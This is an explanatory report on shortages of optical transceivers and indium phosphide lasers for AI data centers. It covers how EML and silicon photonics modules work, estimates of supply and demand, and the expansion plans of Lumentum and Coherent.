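# Optical transceiver and laser shortages in AI data centers

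## How optical transceivers work and why they need scarce lasers

An optical transceiver, or module, is a small pluggable device at each end of a fiber link that converts electrical signals to light and back. Data centers have used these modules for years, but AI has multiplied the demand because training a large model takes thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. Current modules carry 800 gigabits or 1.6 terabits per second (800G or 1.6T) in each direction, and in 2026 buyers want more of them than the industry can make. A few American and Japanese firms dominate the supply of the most advanced lasers used in modules. Chinese companies assemble most of the finished modules, and the United States government is considering whether to keep out new models of Chinese modules.

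### Where copper stops

Copper still carries most of the short connections in an AI cluster. It needs no laser and works well within a rack. But the faster a signal alternates, the more of it the cable loses and the more leaks into neighboring wires. Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity*, from August 2026, puts the practical limit of passive copper at a meter or two once each lane approaches 200 gigabits per second. Fiber loses very little over such distances, and the standard classes of data-center fiber link reach 500 meters, 2 kilometers and 10 kilometers.

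A lane is one of the parallel data channels in a module. An 800G module has either eight lanes of 100 gigabits per second (100G) or four lanes of 200G. A 1.6T module has eight lanes of 200G. Juniper Networks' *1.6T Know Your Transceiver* lists this layout for the company's own products. Each lane may have its own fiber, or several lanes may share one fiber by using different wavelengths. The arrangement affects how many lasers a module needs.

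### From chip to fiber and back

When a processor sends data to a switch across the hall, the electrical signal first crosses a circuit board to reach the transceiver module. The board blurs the signal and distorts its timing. A digital signal processor (DSP) in the module restores the timing and shapes the signal for a driver, which amplifies it to a swing of roughly one volt. That voltage controls a modulator, which varies the brightness of a laser's light, and a lens feeds the light into the fiber.

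At the far end, a photodetector turns the light into a weak current, which an amplifier converts to a usable voltage. A second DSP identifies the transmitted brightness levels and corrects distortion introduced along the way. Data travels in both directions, so each module has a full set of transmitters and receivers.

A pluggable module needs a DSP mainly because of its distance from the chip it serves. Ohata and Shirao (2025), in *Opto-electronic Convergence Technology for Achieving High Capacity and Low Power Consumption*, put the energy use of a pluggable module at about 20 picojoules per bit, which comes to 32 watts for a 1.6T module at full speed. Co-packaged optics (CPO) still needs lasers, but it moves the optics into the same package as the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path enough to remove the DSP. Ohata and Shirao, who work on the technology at Mitsubishi Electric,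 expect it to use about 5 picojoules per bit.

### How an EML writes data onto light

An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) combines a laser that shines steadily with a very fast shutter next to it on the same semiconductor chip. The shutter puts data on the beam. Varying the current through the laser can also do this, but it works poorly at high speeds because the laser takes time to respond and its wavelength wobbles as it does so.

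*Wider-temperature-range CWDM 100Gbps EML Chip for Data Centers* (Azuma and Niwa, 2023) explains how the shutter works. Light from the laser section enters a stack of extremely thin semiconductor layers. With no voltage across them, the layers absorb mainly wavelengths shorter than the laser's, so nearly all the light passes through. A voltage shifts the absorption toward longer wavelengths, including the laser's own, and the layers begin to absorb the light. Physicists call this shift the quantum-confined Stark effect, and engineers use it to control the light's brightness with voltage.

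Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *212Gbps high-power EML for 800G artificial intelligence optical transmissions*, measured the effect on a chip made by Source Photonics. They held the laser current at 50 milliamperes, and the output dimmed as they raised the reverse voltage on the modulator from zero to 2.5 volts. To send data, they used only part of that range, with 0.5 volts for the bright state and 1.5 volts for the dark state.

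A signal with only those two states would carry one bit at a time. Current modules use four brightness levels instead, a scheme with the name PAM4 (four-level pulse amplitude modulation). Each level stands for one of the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, so every symbol carries two bits. A 200G lane would then need 100 billion symbols a second, except that coding and error correction add extra bits and raise the true rate to 212.5 gigabits per second:

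212.5 billion bits per second ÷ 2 bits per symbol = 106.25 billion symbols per second

The chip company Credo gives this rate for its *1.6T DR8 Silicon Photonics Chip*. Some 200G links add another layer of error correction and run at 113.4 billion symbols per second. A 100G lane needs about 53 billion. A symbol therefore lasts about 19 trillionths of a second on a 100G lane and about 9 trillionths on a 200G lane.

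### Why a 200G chip is harder to make

Halving the time per symbol requires a modulator that responds faster but still separates bright from dark clearly, and these two requirements conflict. *200Gbps EML Chip and PD Chip for 800Gbps/1.6Tbps Transmission for Data Center* (Okuda, Takemura and colleagues, 2025) describes the conflict in Mitsubishi Electric's own design. A 100G modulator has to follow electrical signals up to about 35 gigahertz, and a 200G modulator up to about 60. The modulator stores charge like a small capacitor, which the driver must fill and empty for every symbol. A shorter modulator stores less charge and so responds faster, but it also absorbs less light, which narrows the gap between bright and dark. That is a serious loss with four signal levels, because three distinguishable steps have to fit inside the gap.

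Okuda and colleagues recovered the contrast by etching the modulator into a tall, narrow ridge, which confines more of the light to the absorbing layer. Their chips had bandwidths ranging from 60 to 76 gigahertz. The brightest level was three to four times as strong as the dimmest, above the draft Ethernet standard's target of about 2.2 times. Huang and colleagues reached a bandwidth of about 65 gigahertz with a different design.

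Mitsubishi Electric has mass-produced a 200G chip since April 2024, although the standard was still going through ballots in August 2026, according to D'Ambrosia (2026), in *IEEE P802.3dj*, a message to a mailing list of the standards body. But the 200G chips leave less room than the 100G ones for the small variations that any chip factory produces. Azuma and Niwa's 100G chip reached 48 to 53 gigahertz when it needed 35, while the slowest of the 200G results only just meets its requirement.

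Heat makes this worse. For each degree Celsius an EML warms, the laser's wavelength shifts by about 0.1 nanometers and the modulator's absorption spectrum by about 0.5 nanometers. Over the 5 to 85 degree range that Azuma and Niwa designed for, the gap between them changes by about 32 nanometers. Brightness and contrast both depend on this gap, so the designer has to choose an initial gap that works at both ends of the range.

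The lasers must also be reliable. Huang and colleagues estimate that an 800G module should have no more than 200 failures per billion hours of operation, which allows about 15 for each laser. They ran their chips for 3,000 hours at 85 degrees without a failure and projected a rate of about 3 per billion hours. They had to extrapolate that rate from slow aging curves because a chip can take decades to wear out.

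### One steady laser for several lanes

The main alternative, silicon photonics, moves the fast modulation from the laser to modulators on a silicon chip, where light travels through channels. A continuous-wave (CW) laser supplies a steady beam. A common type of modulator splits the beam into two arms and uses a voltage to delay the light in one arm relative to the other. Where the arms rejoin, the two waves reinforce or cancel each other depending on the delay. The voltage therefore again sets the brightness, and the same four levels carry two bits.

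Because the laser carries no data, one laser can serve several lanes, usually four in current designs. Marvell's *Silicon Photonics Comes of Age* describes a 1.6T module in which two CW lasers feed four lanes each. *Multi-Channel Silicon-Organic Hybrid PICs for 200G/λ and 400G/λ PAM4 Transmission* (Johnson, Novack and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype 1.6T chip with the same arrangement. The vendor FiberMall says an 800G module with eight 100G lanes also uses two CW lasers, whereas the conventional version uses eight EMLs.

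Some designs use more lasers than this, and others use fewer. A 1.6T chip from the American company OpenLight has four lasers for its eight lanes, according to Converge Digest's *OpenLight Samples 1.6Tbps Silicon Photonics PIC with Integrated Lasers and Modulators*. *Net 3.2 Tbps 225 Gbaud PAM4 O-Band IM/DD 2 km Transmission* (2025) describes a laboratory demonstration in which a single strong laser fed all eight lanes. Lanes can share a laser only if they can use the same wavelength, so a module that sends four wavelengths down one fiber needs a separate laser for each.

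Modules that use EMLs need one laser per lane. Mitsubishi Electric (2023) specified four of its 200G chips for an 800G module and eight for a 1.6T module. Marvell's article lists only four EMLs for a 1.6T module with eight lanes, which conflicts with Mitsubishi's figures and is probably an error.

A CW laser for silicon photonics is shared among several lanes, so it has to be considerably more powerful than the laser inside an EML. The two laser inputs on Johnson and colleagues' chip accept up to about 63 milliwatts each. Divided among four lanes, that is 16 milliwatts per lane before modulator losses, which they designed to be a little over 40 percent. Huang and colleagues' EML produced 15 milliwatts for one lane at a modest current. Marvell, which sells silicon photonics, nonetheless says CW lasers are easier to make, cheaper and available from more suppliers. The first claim has some basis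 in physics, since a CW laser has no 60-gigahertz section to get right.

### Why both designs need indium phosphide

Silicon guides light well because it is transparent at the wavelengths that data-center links use, around 1,310 nanometers, but it is a poor material for the laser. A semiconductor laser emits light when an electron drops into a vacant state, called a hole, and gives up its energy as a photon. In silicon, the available electrons and holes have different momentum. A photon carries away almost none, so the electron can emit light only if a vibration of the crystal makes up the difference. This is rare, and most of the energy ends up as heat.

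Indium phosphide (InP) and the alloys that manufacturers grow on it in thin layers have no such mismatch. Manufacturers can adjust the alloy to emit light near 1,310 nanometers, where pulses spread very little in ordinary fiber. *Scalable Emitter Photonic Integrated Circuits on an Open-Access Indium Phosphide Foundry* describes InP as the only available material that can amplify, rapidly modulate and detect light, although that comparison concerns the longer wavelengths around 1,550 nanometers. An EML needs to amplify and rapidly modulate light on one chip.

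Silicon photonics reduces the number of InP lasers in a module but does not eliminate them, because the module still needs a source of continuous-wave (CW) light. Its maker buys finished laser chips and attaches them to the silicon. Marvell's *Highly Integrated Silicon Photonics Light Engines in High Speed Data Transport* describes one process that does this with gold-tin solder. Lumentum, an American laser company, builds its *CW Lasers for Silicon Photonics Transceivers* on the same InP platform as its EMLs. The module's photodetectors add to the demand for InP wafers, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

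For very short links, some makers avoid the scarce lasers by using a different kind, the VCSEL (vertical-cavity surface-emitting laser), which is made of gallium arsenide. Nvidia had bought close to two million VCSEL modules by early 2024 and planned to buy four million more that year, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *LightCounting* (2024). *LightCounting* also predicted that the VCSEL revival would be short because Nvidia was turning to silicon photonics for its next generation.

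### From wafer to cloud operator

Production begins with a polished InP wafer. Leading suppliers include Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals of Japan, and AXT, an American company that manufactures in China. The next step is epitaxy, the growth of the thin crystal layers that emit, absorb or detect light. Laser companies do much of this themselves, but TrendForce reports that many now send part of the work to specialists such as IntelliEPI and VPEC so they can keep their own equipment free for lasers.

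Few firms make the laser chips in quantity. According to TrendForce figures in Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers* (2026), Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric have about 72 percent of the EML market. Broadcom and Sumitomo Electric lead in CW lasers, followed by Coherent and the Taiwanese firms LandMark and LuxNet, and the five together hold about 74 percent of capacity. James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*, writes that Lumentum and Coherent alone hold most of the world's InP capacity. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's ranking, at least by number of lasers, which puts Broadcom, Lumentum and Sumitomo Electric at the top with a combined 55 percent.

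Module makers combine the lasers with DSPs from companies such as Marvell and Broadcom, and with drivers, detectors and lenses. InnoLight and Eoptolink of China lead this step. Coherent and Lumentum also make modules, and Lumentum entered the business by buying Cloud Light. LightCounting's *Making sense of two notable transceiver deals* noted in 2023 that the purchase would turn Lumentum's laser customers into its competitors.

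The final buyers in the chain are the hyperscalers, which are very large cloud operators such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and Nvidia, which builds networks around its own processors. Nvidia, Google and Meta have reserved capacity directly with laser suppliers, and Nvidia has invested $2 billion in each of Lumentum and Coherent. A module maker may therefore find that its own customer has already reserved the lasers it needs.

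### The lasers in one cluster

In a cluster of 100,000 AI chips with one 800G network port each, the chips might connect to a first tier of switches, the first tier to a second, and the second to a third. If the network has no oversubscription, meaning every tier can carry all the traffic the chips can send at once, each of these three sets of connections needs 100,000 links of 800G, one per chip port. That makes 300,000 links, and since each link needs a module at both ends, the cluster needs 600,000 modules.

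If every link is optical and every module uses EMLs, the cluster needs 4.8 million lasers at 100G per lane, or 2.4 million at 200G. Using copper for the first tier eliminates 100,000 optical links and their 200,000 modules, a third of the total. The table also includes silicon photonics, assuming four lanes share each CW laser.

| Design of the 800G module | Lasers per module | All links optical | Copper on the first tier |
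|---|---|---|---|
| EML, eight 100G lanes | 8 | 4.8 million | 3.2 million |
| EML, four 200G lanes | 4 | 2.4 million | 1.6 million |
| CW laser, eight 100G lanes | 2 | 1.2 million | 0.8 million |
| CW laser, four 200G lanes | 1 | 0.6 million | 0.4 million |

A real cluster will differ because operators often accept some oversubscription in the upper tiers, which reduces the number of links, while spare modules and separate storage networks add to the module count. Replacing two 800G modules with one 1.6T module reduces the number of modules but leaves the number of lasers unchanged if the lanes run at the same speed. The saving from copper also depends on the floor plan. At 200G per lane, a passive copper cable reaches only a meter or two, so the first switch must be in the same rack as the chips it serves or in the next one.

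## Whether lasers or module factories limit supply

A manufacturer cannot ship an eight-laser module if it is missing one laser, the DSP or a lens, so output depends on whichever part or process is in shortest supply. Laser companies and several market research firms think lasers are the limit. Cignal AI, another research firm, argues that module factories would be harder to expand. New assembly lines will stand partly idle if lasers are the limit, and new laser plants will bring buyers few extra modules if factories are.

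### The case for lasers

By December 2025 Nvidia had reserved a large part of the world's EML capacity, according to TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025). Nvidia's silicon photonics and CPO products were taking longer than expected, so it still needed pluggable modules and the EMLs inside them. The reservations pushed lead times beyond 2027. Other buyers turned to CW lasers, but TrendForce found that the supply of those was tightening too. CW laser makers wait a long time for new equipment, and they need a lot of labor to cut wafers into chips and test how the chips age.

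Quartr's *Lumentum (LITE) J.P. Morgan 54th Annual Global Technology, Media and Communications Conference*, a summary of a May 2026 investor talk, reports that Nvidia holds a significant part of Lumentum's capacity under long-term agreements. Such reservations affect who receives lasers but not how many the factories make. A buyer without one can wait more than a year even if the industry falls only slightly short of demand, so long lead times are weak evidence of a large shortage.

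Lumentum told investors in November 2025 that the gap between EML supply and demand had widened to 25 to 30 percent, according to StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc (LITE) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the earnings call. In March, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum CEO* (2026) gave the same range, with the company's factories running at full capacity, and James put the shortfall at 30 percent in July. The gap stayed about the same for eight months while Lumentum's EML business set records, so demand must have grown about as fast as output.

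These percentages measure shortages in different ways. TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026) estimates that demand exceeded Lumentum's laser capacity by roughly 30 percent in 2025, so the company could meet about 77 percent of demand. A supplier whose shipments are 30 percent below demand meets only 70 percent of it.

Lumentum's order book has lengthened much faster than the gap between supply and demand has grown. In March the company had sold out through the end of 2027. In April its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, told Bloomberg that "we would be sold out through all of 2028 within two quarters," according to Stocktwits' *Lumentum Stock Set For Fresh Peak*. On October 9 he said that Lumentum had sold out into early 2029, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *缺货看不到尽头！美国光通信龙头：2029年初的产能也已售罄* (2026). He added that about 70 percent of demand for some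 products would go unmet into 2027, and 30 percent for others into 2028. Another Chinese account of the interview, 张's *Lumentum CEO：公司光学器件售罄至2029年，部分产品需求缺口达70%*, reports that the 70 percent gap would end before 2027.

Neither account names the products. Lumentum also sells optical switches, as well as pump lasers that power the amplifiers on long fiber routes between data centers. In May it described pump lasers as scarcer than EMLs, according to Converge Digest's *Lumentum revenue soars 90 as AI data center optics drive record quarter*. The 70 percent figure may therefore have nothing to do with the lasers inside modules. A later sold-out date also does not necessarily mean a deeper shortage. TrendForce's *InP Shortage Emerges as AI Optical Interconnect Bottleneck* (2026) reports that customers now order further ahead and pay substantial deposits, so a factory can sell out years in advance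 without falling further behind demand.

Lumentum also gains when customers believe that lasers are scarce, because they accept higher prices and commit earlier. Its gross margin rose from 37.8 to 50.4 percent in the year to June 2026. Its finance chief credited better use of the factories, a more profitable product mix and higher prices on some products, according to StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. The company's contracts are stronger evidence of a shortage than its interviews. In May it was negotiating prepayments and take-or-pay terms, under which a customer must pay for the lasers even if it no longer wants them. Ordinary orders are weaker evidence, since a buyer who fears a shortage may place the same order with several suppliers.

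Few other firms can make up the shortfall. Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric hold most of the EML market, and TrendForce also lists Coherent and Sumitomo Electric as suppliers. It does not give separate shares for 200G EMLs. At Lumentum, 200G chips brought in just over a quarter of EML revenue in the three months to June 2026, and most of the demand was still for 100G chips.

### Where laser production is tight

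Analysts who think lasers limit supply disagree about which step of laser production is the bottleneck. TrendForce emphasizes indium and InP wafers. Refiners recover indium mainly as a by-product of zinc, so they cannot easily raise output, and manufacturers of large InP crystals take years to improve their yields. In its May talk, Lumentum also mentioned shortages of wafers and equipment. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* puts the main limit at the next step, epitaxy, because the makers of the machines that grow the crystal layers have long order backlogs.

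In *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints*, Martin Vallo, an analyst at the research firm Yole Group, objects to the phrase "InP shortage" because raw wafers are only part of the problem. Buyers need more capacity that can reliably turn wafers into lasers good enough for 200G lanes. A laser company has to grow the layers, process and package the chips, run them under stress to expose early failures, and convince a hyperscaler that they will last.

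A shortage of wafers or epitaxy would limit the supply of EMLs, CW lasers and photodetectors together, whereas a shortage of approved 200G chips would mainly limit the fastest modules. A buyer could avoid some of the 200G shortage by choosing silicon photonics or staying with 100G lanes. However, Vallo warns that silicon photonics often only moves the bottleneck to CW lasers, the yield of the silicon chips, or the delicate work of coupling light between laser and chip.

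### The case for module factories

In August 2026, after Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission was preparing to ban new Chinese modules, Cignal AI argued that module manufacturing was the hardest part of the supply chain to scale. It said the limit was "assembly, test, and qualified capacity." Qualified capacity means factories whose products a customer has already tested and approved.

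Companies outside China make most of the high-end lasers, so a ban would leave that supply in place. But it would put roughly half of the world's module manufacturing capacity at risk, and Broadcom, Coherent and Lumentum lack the assembly lines to replace it. Fabrinet, which builds modules under contract, could expand, but Cignal AI thinks replacing the Chinese suppliers would take it years. Laser makers are already adding capacity.

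That is a strong argument about what would happen after a ban, but it does not show what limits output now, while the Chinese factories are still running and buying lasers. Cignal AI itself acknowledges a current "supply crunch for lasers".

Cignal AI's figures also suggest that module factories can grow quickly. They imply that InnoLight's quarterly revenue from data-center optics rose about 2.7-fold in the year to early 2026. Some of that increase may come from faster, more expensive modules, and InnoLight must have found enough lasers to build them. Lumentum, by comparison, expects its EML output to grow by just over 50 percent in the year to December 2026. Across the industry, TrendForce expects shipments of modules at 800G and above to grow 2.6-fold, from 24 million in 2025 to nearly 63 million in 2026, while laser capacity only doubles. Module makers can increase shipments faster than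 laser capacity grows partly by using designs with fewer lasers.

Companies that assemble modules mostly blame parts shortages. Fabrinet told investors that widespread shortages had held its shipments below demand, according to Cignal AI. Lumentum, which also makes modules, said in August that its factories had met their production plans, but that tight supplies of certain components had kept shipments of modules and optical switches below demand. In May, Semiconductor Today quoted Hurlston as saying that supply constraints on critical components kept shipments "well below customer demand."

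These statements suggest that parts limit supply more than factories do, at least outside China. Assemblers have some reason to blame their suppliers rather than their own production lines, but they would also profit from telling customers that they had the parts and needed only more assembly capacity, and they did not say this. The statements do not prove that the missing parts are lasers. Lumentum did not name its scarce components, and it expected to put its own CW lasers in only about 20 percent of its modules, so it may have been short of other firms' lasers or of some other component.

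Module factories lose some output when making the newer designs, and adding floor space would not fix this quickly. According to IEEE ComSoc, 800G and 1.6T modules and CPO are harder to package and test, which lowers yields and delays final approval.

### DSPs and smaller parts

Vallo ranks DSPs as the second constraint after lasers. These chips come from the same advanced semiconductor factories as other leading processors, so a module maker cannot simply turn to an older plant. Cignal AI notes that MaxLinear, a DSP supplier, raised its sales guidance for the chips in the second quarter of 2026 but postponed its 1.6T production.

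Vallo considers the passive parts underrated as a constraint on supply. A module needs connectors, lenses, filters, fiber arrays, and isolators, which stop reflected light from re-entering the laser. Higher speeds require tighter tolerances for all of them, and a factory with plenty of lasers can still stop because it lacks a small glass part. In Vallo's account, qualifying thousands of tiny components at very high volume is harder than assembling the module.

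A silicon photonics module needs fewer lasers, but it usually needs the same DSP and at least as much care in aligning the light. As more makers adopt this design, lasers become less likely to run out first, and a shortage of another part can limit supply instead.

### Comparing lasers with modules

TrendForce's forecasts allow a rough check. If all 63 million modules that it expects in 2026 had eight lanes and an EML for each lane, they would need 504 million lasers. TrendForce's *AI Data Center Expansion to Drive Combined Monthly Capacity* puts the combined capacity for EMLs and CW lasers at about 50.7 million a month in 2026, double the previous level. Over twelve months that would be:

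50.7 million × 12 = 608 million lasers

This appears to leave more than 100 million to spare, but TrendForce does not say when in 2026 capacity reaches that rate. If capacity rose steadily over the year from half that rate, it would average about 38 million a month and total about 456 million.

The number of lasers that buyers need is also uncertain, as the following cases show.

| Assumption for 2026 | Lasers needed |
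|---|---|
| 63 million modules, half with eight EMLs and half with two CW lasers | 315 million |
| 63 million modules, all with eight EMLs | 504 million |
| The same, plus 31 million 400G modules with four EMLs each | 628 million |
| 82 million modules, all with eight EMLs | 655 million |

The 400G case subtracts TrendForce's 24 million modules at 800G and above from Yole's count of more than 55 million at 400G and above in 2025. It assumes that makers ship as many 400G modules in 2026 as they did in 2025. The last case raises the module count by 30 percent to allow for unfilled orders, because TrendForce's 63 million is a forecast of shipments, which already reflects any shortage. Comparing laser capacity with shipments can show whether makers have enough lasers for the modules they expect to sell, but not whether they have enough to meet demand.

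The raw totals do not demonstrate a laser shortage. Of the four cases, the half-and-half one has the most realistic mix of designs, though the true mix is uncertain, and it needs far fewer lasers than even the lower capacity estimate. With 456 million lasers available, the 63 million modules would run short only if more than about 87 percent of them used eight EMLs and the rest used two CW lasers. Demand for these lasers would be lower still because some modules would have four lanes instead of eight and the shortest links can use VCSELs.

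Some types of laser can still be in short supply. The 50.7 million figure combines EMLs with CW lasers, and a module designed for one cannot use the other. A 100G EML also cannot run a 200G lane. Yole expects more than 10 million 1.6T modules in 2026, which would need up to 80 million 200G EMLs, but TrendForce does not give the share of capacity that can make them. Lumentum is preparing its newest tools to make both EMLs and CW lasers, so it can shift some production between them, but each wafer used for one is unavailable for the other.

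Yield losses could also close the gap. TrendForce does not specify whether it counts chips before or after testing. If it counts them before, a loss of 17 percent would reduce 608 million chips to about 504 million. Some of the lasers that pass will come from suppliers a hyperscaler has not approved, and Nvidia has first claim on many of the rest. Optical switches and CPO also use CW lasers. The evidence best fits a shortage of fast, approved lasers for buyers who did not reserve them, rather than a shortage of InP lasers in general.

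### How large the module shortage is

McKinsey's *Opportunities in networking optics* gives the largest estimates of the shortage. It projects that production of 800G modules will fall 40 to 60 percent short of demand through 2027, and that supply of 1.6T modules will stay 30 to 40 percent short through 2029. The public summary is undated and cites McKinsey's own analysis for the figures without explaining the method.

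If about 53 million of TrendForce's 63 million modules are 800G and the other 10 million are 1.6T, McKinsey's percentages imply that customers would want roughly 100 to 150 million in total in 2026. Yole expects makers to ship about 150 million modules at 800G and above in "2026 and 2027," apparently as a two-year total. The top of McKinsey's range for 2026 alone would therefore match Yole's forecast for both years. Demand could be that high, but McKinsey may have counted duplicate orders or used an older, lower supply forecast.

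IEEE ComSoc reports a smaller gap, with demand about 30 percent above supply in August 2026. The source of that number is unclear, and it may not be an independent estimate because it matches the figure Lumentum has used for EMLs. If demand is 30 percent above supply, supply is about 23 percent below demand, a much smaller shortfall than McKinsey's lowest figure for either speed.

The estimates all show demand for modules exceeding supply, but none separates the modules lost to missing lasers from those lost to other causes. Doing so would require figures on unfinished modules and idle assembly lines. The case that factories limit supply would be much stronger if makers had stocks of lasers waiting for free lines, while lines standing idle as DSPs and lenses piled up would clearly show that lasers were the limit.

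### Effects on AI clusters

A shortfall in module shipments does not necessarily delay clusters. An operator can give scarce modules to its most urgent site, accept more oversubscription in the upper tiers of the network, or use copper where the racks are close enough. A cluster may also be waiting for power or processors, in which case late optics do not delay it further.

Cignal AI, TrendForce and Vallo describe scarce lasers, longer waits and limits on growth, but none of them names a cluster that opened late for lack of optics. Operators have reason to keep such delays private, so the lack of named cases is only weak evidence that the shortage has been harmless. Cignal AI predicts that a ban on Chinese modules would raise prices and slow construction.

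LightCounting found in August 2026 that cloud builders were expanding from two or three optical suppliers to between five and seven, IEEE ComSoc reports. Each new supplier's modules must pass the operator's tests before they can go into a cluster, which adds engineering work for the operator even if the cluster opens on time.

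## How soon new factories and other designs can relieve the shortage

Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by more than two years. In April 2026, LightCounting expected it to fade by the end of the year. In October, Lumentum's Hurlston said he could see no end to the shortage, and the company was sold out into early 2029, according to JRJ's *订单排到2029年！光通信巨头：缺口高达70%，看不到尽头* (2026). When the shortage ends depends on how fast laser output can grow and whether designs that need fewer lasers save more of them than rising demand uses up.

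### The two forecasts

许 reports in *InP短缺将比内存更严峻”！Lumentum、SemiAnalysis警告：光互联成AI新瓶颈* that LightCounting put demand for transceivers about 30 percent above supply and expected growth in Ethernet transceivers to slow from 82 percent in 2025 to 65 percent in 2026. 许 sees reason for optimism because laser makers can raise output by moving existing lines to larger wafers, whereas relieving a memory-chip shortage takes new factories and about three years. In *Optical Stocks Climb as Analysts Flag AI Bottleneck*, Moadel (2026) thinks Coherent's new capacity could end the shortage.

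A simple case shows how much depends on demand. Suppose demand is 30 percent above supply and laser output doubles over the next year:

2 ÷ 1.3 = 1.54

The gap closes only if demand grows by less than 54 percent. At 65 percent growth, demand would still exceed supply by about 7 percent. Analysts with the same forecast of factory output could therefore disagree about whether the shortage will end.

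News since April makes LightCounting's date look less likely. In July Hurlston said Lumentum's shortfall had grown since the previous quarter. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026) reports that the company's laser and other optoelectronic capacity was still effectively sold out in November. Caixin's *Coherent数据中心业务营收增79% 预计光模块需求持续增长* (2026) reports that Coherent expects no marked risk of oversupply through 2028. That prediction is weaker than Hurlston's because it would also hold if supply and demand came into balance.

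Marvell agreed in November to buy Lumentum in a deal worth $115 billion, about 38 times Lumentum's revenue in the year to June 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn*. The price makes little sense unless laser sales keep rising for years, which could happen without a shortage. Marvell is paying entirely in its own shares, so it risks less than a cash buyer would. The companies expect to close the deal in the first half of 2028, and it will not by itself increase the supply of lasers.

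### What the laser makers are building

Lumentum planned in late 2025 to expand its indium phosphide (InP) capacity by 40 percent within three quarters. By its earnings call in early 2026, it had completed more than half of that expansion in a single quarter and was looking for a new site or an acquisition, according to Statementdog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc (LITE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. In May, Lumentum's Japanese wafer plant was still "fully allocated," although the company was shipping twice as many laser chips as a year earlier, MarketBeat reports.

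That plant is in Sagamihara, near Tokyo. Lumentum acquired it in 2018 when it bought Oclaro, which had inherited Hitachi's optical research. JRJ reports that Lumentum multiplied the plant's capacity by 12 in the two years to October 2026, plans to spend at least $350 million more on the site and neighboring facilities, and has expanded its plant at Caswell in Britain. The 12-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the shipments, since doubling every year would give only a fourfold increase over two years. It may cover only one product or one stage of production.

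Lumentum's biggest addition is a 240,000-square-foot plant in Greensboro, North Carolina, which it bought from the chipmaker Qorvo, reportedly for $18 million (*Lumentum to fabricate InP lasers at major new US fab*, 2026). Lumentum plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars converting it to 6-inch InP wafers and expects production to ramp up in mid-2028. The announcement names CW lasers and ultra-high-power lasers as products but does not mention EMLs.

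Coherent expected to double its InP capacity by the end of June 2026, a quarter ahead of plan, and then to more than double it again by the end of 2027. Together, the two steps would more than quadruple capacity.

| Company and site | Expansion | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lumentum, existing InP plants | 40 percent more capacity | Three-quarter plan, more than half complete by early 2026 |
| Lumentum, Sagamihara and neighboring facilities | At least $350 million more | Company gave no completion date |
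| Lumentum, Greensboro | New 6-inch plant | Production ramp in mid-2028 |
| Coherent, own InP plants | First doubling | Target of end of June 2026 |
| Coherent, own InP plants | More than a second doubling | Target of end of 2027 |

Broadcom, Mitsubishi Electric and Sumitomo Electric matter as much as Lumentum and Coherent, but there is less public information about their plans. TrendForce includes them in its forecast that laser capacity will double in 2026, but doesn't give sites or budgets for each company. A forecast based only on announcements from Lumentum and Coherent could therefore miss much of the new supply.

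### What Nvidia's $4 billion buys

Nvidia invested in Lumentum and Coherent in March 2026. According to 许, Nvidia's agreement with Coherent covers high-power CW lasers, external laser modules and the fiber arrays that carry light to the chips. Lumentum says that Nvidia will be a customer of the Greensboro plant and that their agreements also support research. Lumentum can sell the plant's lasers to other companies.

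Most of these products are for CPO, which usually keeps its lasers in a separate module. The investments may therefore do little to help a buyer who needs EMLs for pluggable modules in 2027.

A lack of money does not seem to be limiting Lumentum's expansion. Its capital spending rose from $76 million in the quarter ending September 2025 to $167 million in the quarter ending June 2026. Spending over those four quarters totaled $452 million, so Nvidia's $2 billion would cover more than four years at that rate. Lumentum still had $2.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*. Hyperscalers have also offered to help fund new capacity, as 张 reports. Guaranteed funding makes laser makers more willing to build, but it does not speed up crystal growth or shorten aging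 tests.

### Why expansion is slow

Hurlston says a company like Lumentum needs three to five years to build new capacity. Lumentum's Greensboro site should take a little over two years because the company bought a working chip plant with experienced staff. Adding tools to an existing InP plant is even faster, as the 40 percent expansion showed, but this works only while the plant has room for them.

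Every extra laser needs part of an InP wafer. To supply 6-inch wafers, Sumitomo Electric, JX Advanced Metals and AXT must grow larger crystals, which are more likely to develop defects as they cool unevenly. InP is also brittle, so large wafers break easily. AXT's factories in China expose its customers to export controls. If wafer suppliers do not expand along with the laser makers, the new laser plants will compete for the same wafers.

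The laser maker then has to grow active layers that are uniform across the whole wafer, which is harder on a larger wafer. It then processes the wafer, cuts it into chips and runs aging tests. Huang and colleagues tested their 200G chips for 3,000 hours, or 125 days. Engineers who find a fault late in such a test may have to change the process and start again.

Customers usually repeat part of the approval process when a laser they already use comes from a new production line, because small manufacturing changes can alter the chip's lifespan. A new plant may therefore produce wafers for months before it eases the shortage for a hyperscaler.

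### What a larger wafer gains

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says most of the industry still uses InP wafers of 2 to 4 inches, as 许 reports. Silicon factories use 12-inch wafers. Doubling the diameter from 3 to 6 inches, or from about 75 to 150 millimeters, quadruples the area:

(150 ÷ 75)² = 4

Chips near the edge are often unusable, and a larger wafer has less edge for its area. If both wafers lose a 3-millimeter ring, the gain rises slightly:

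(144 ÷ 69)² = 4.4

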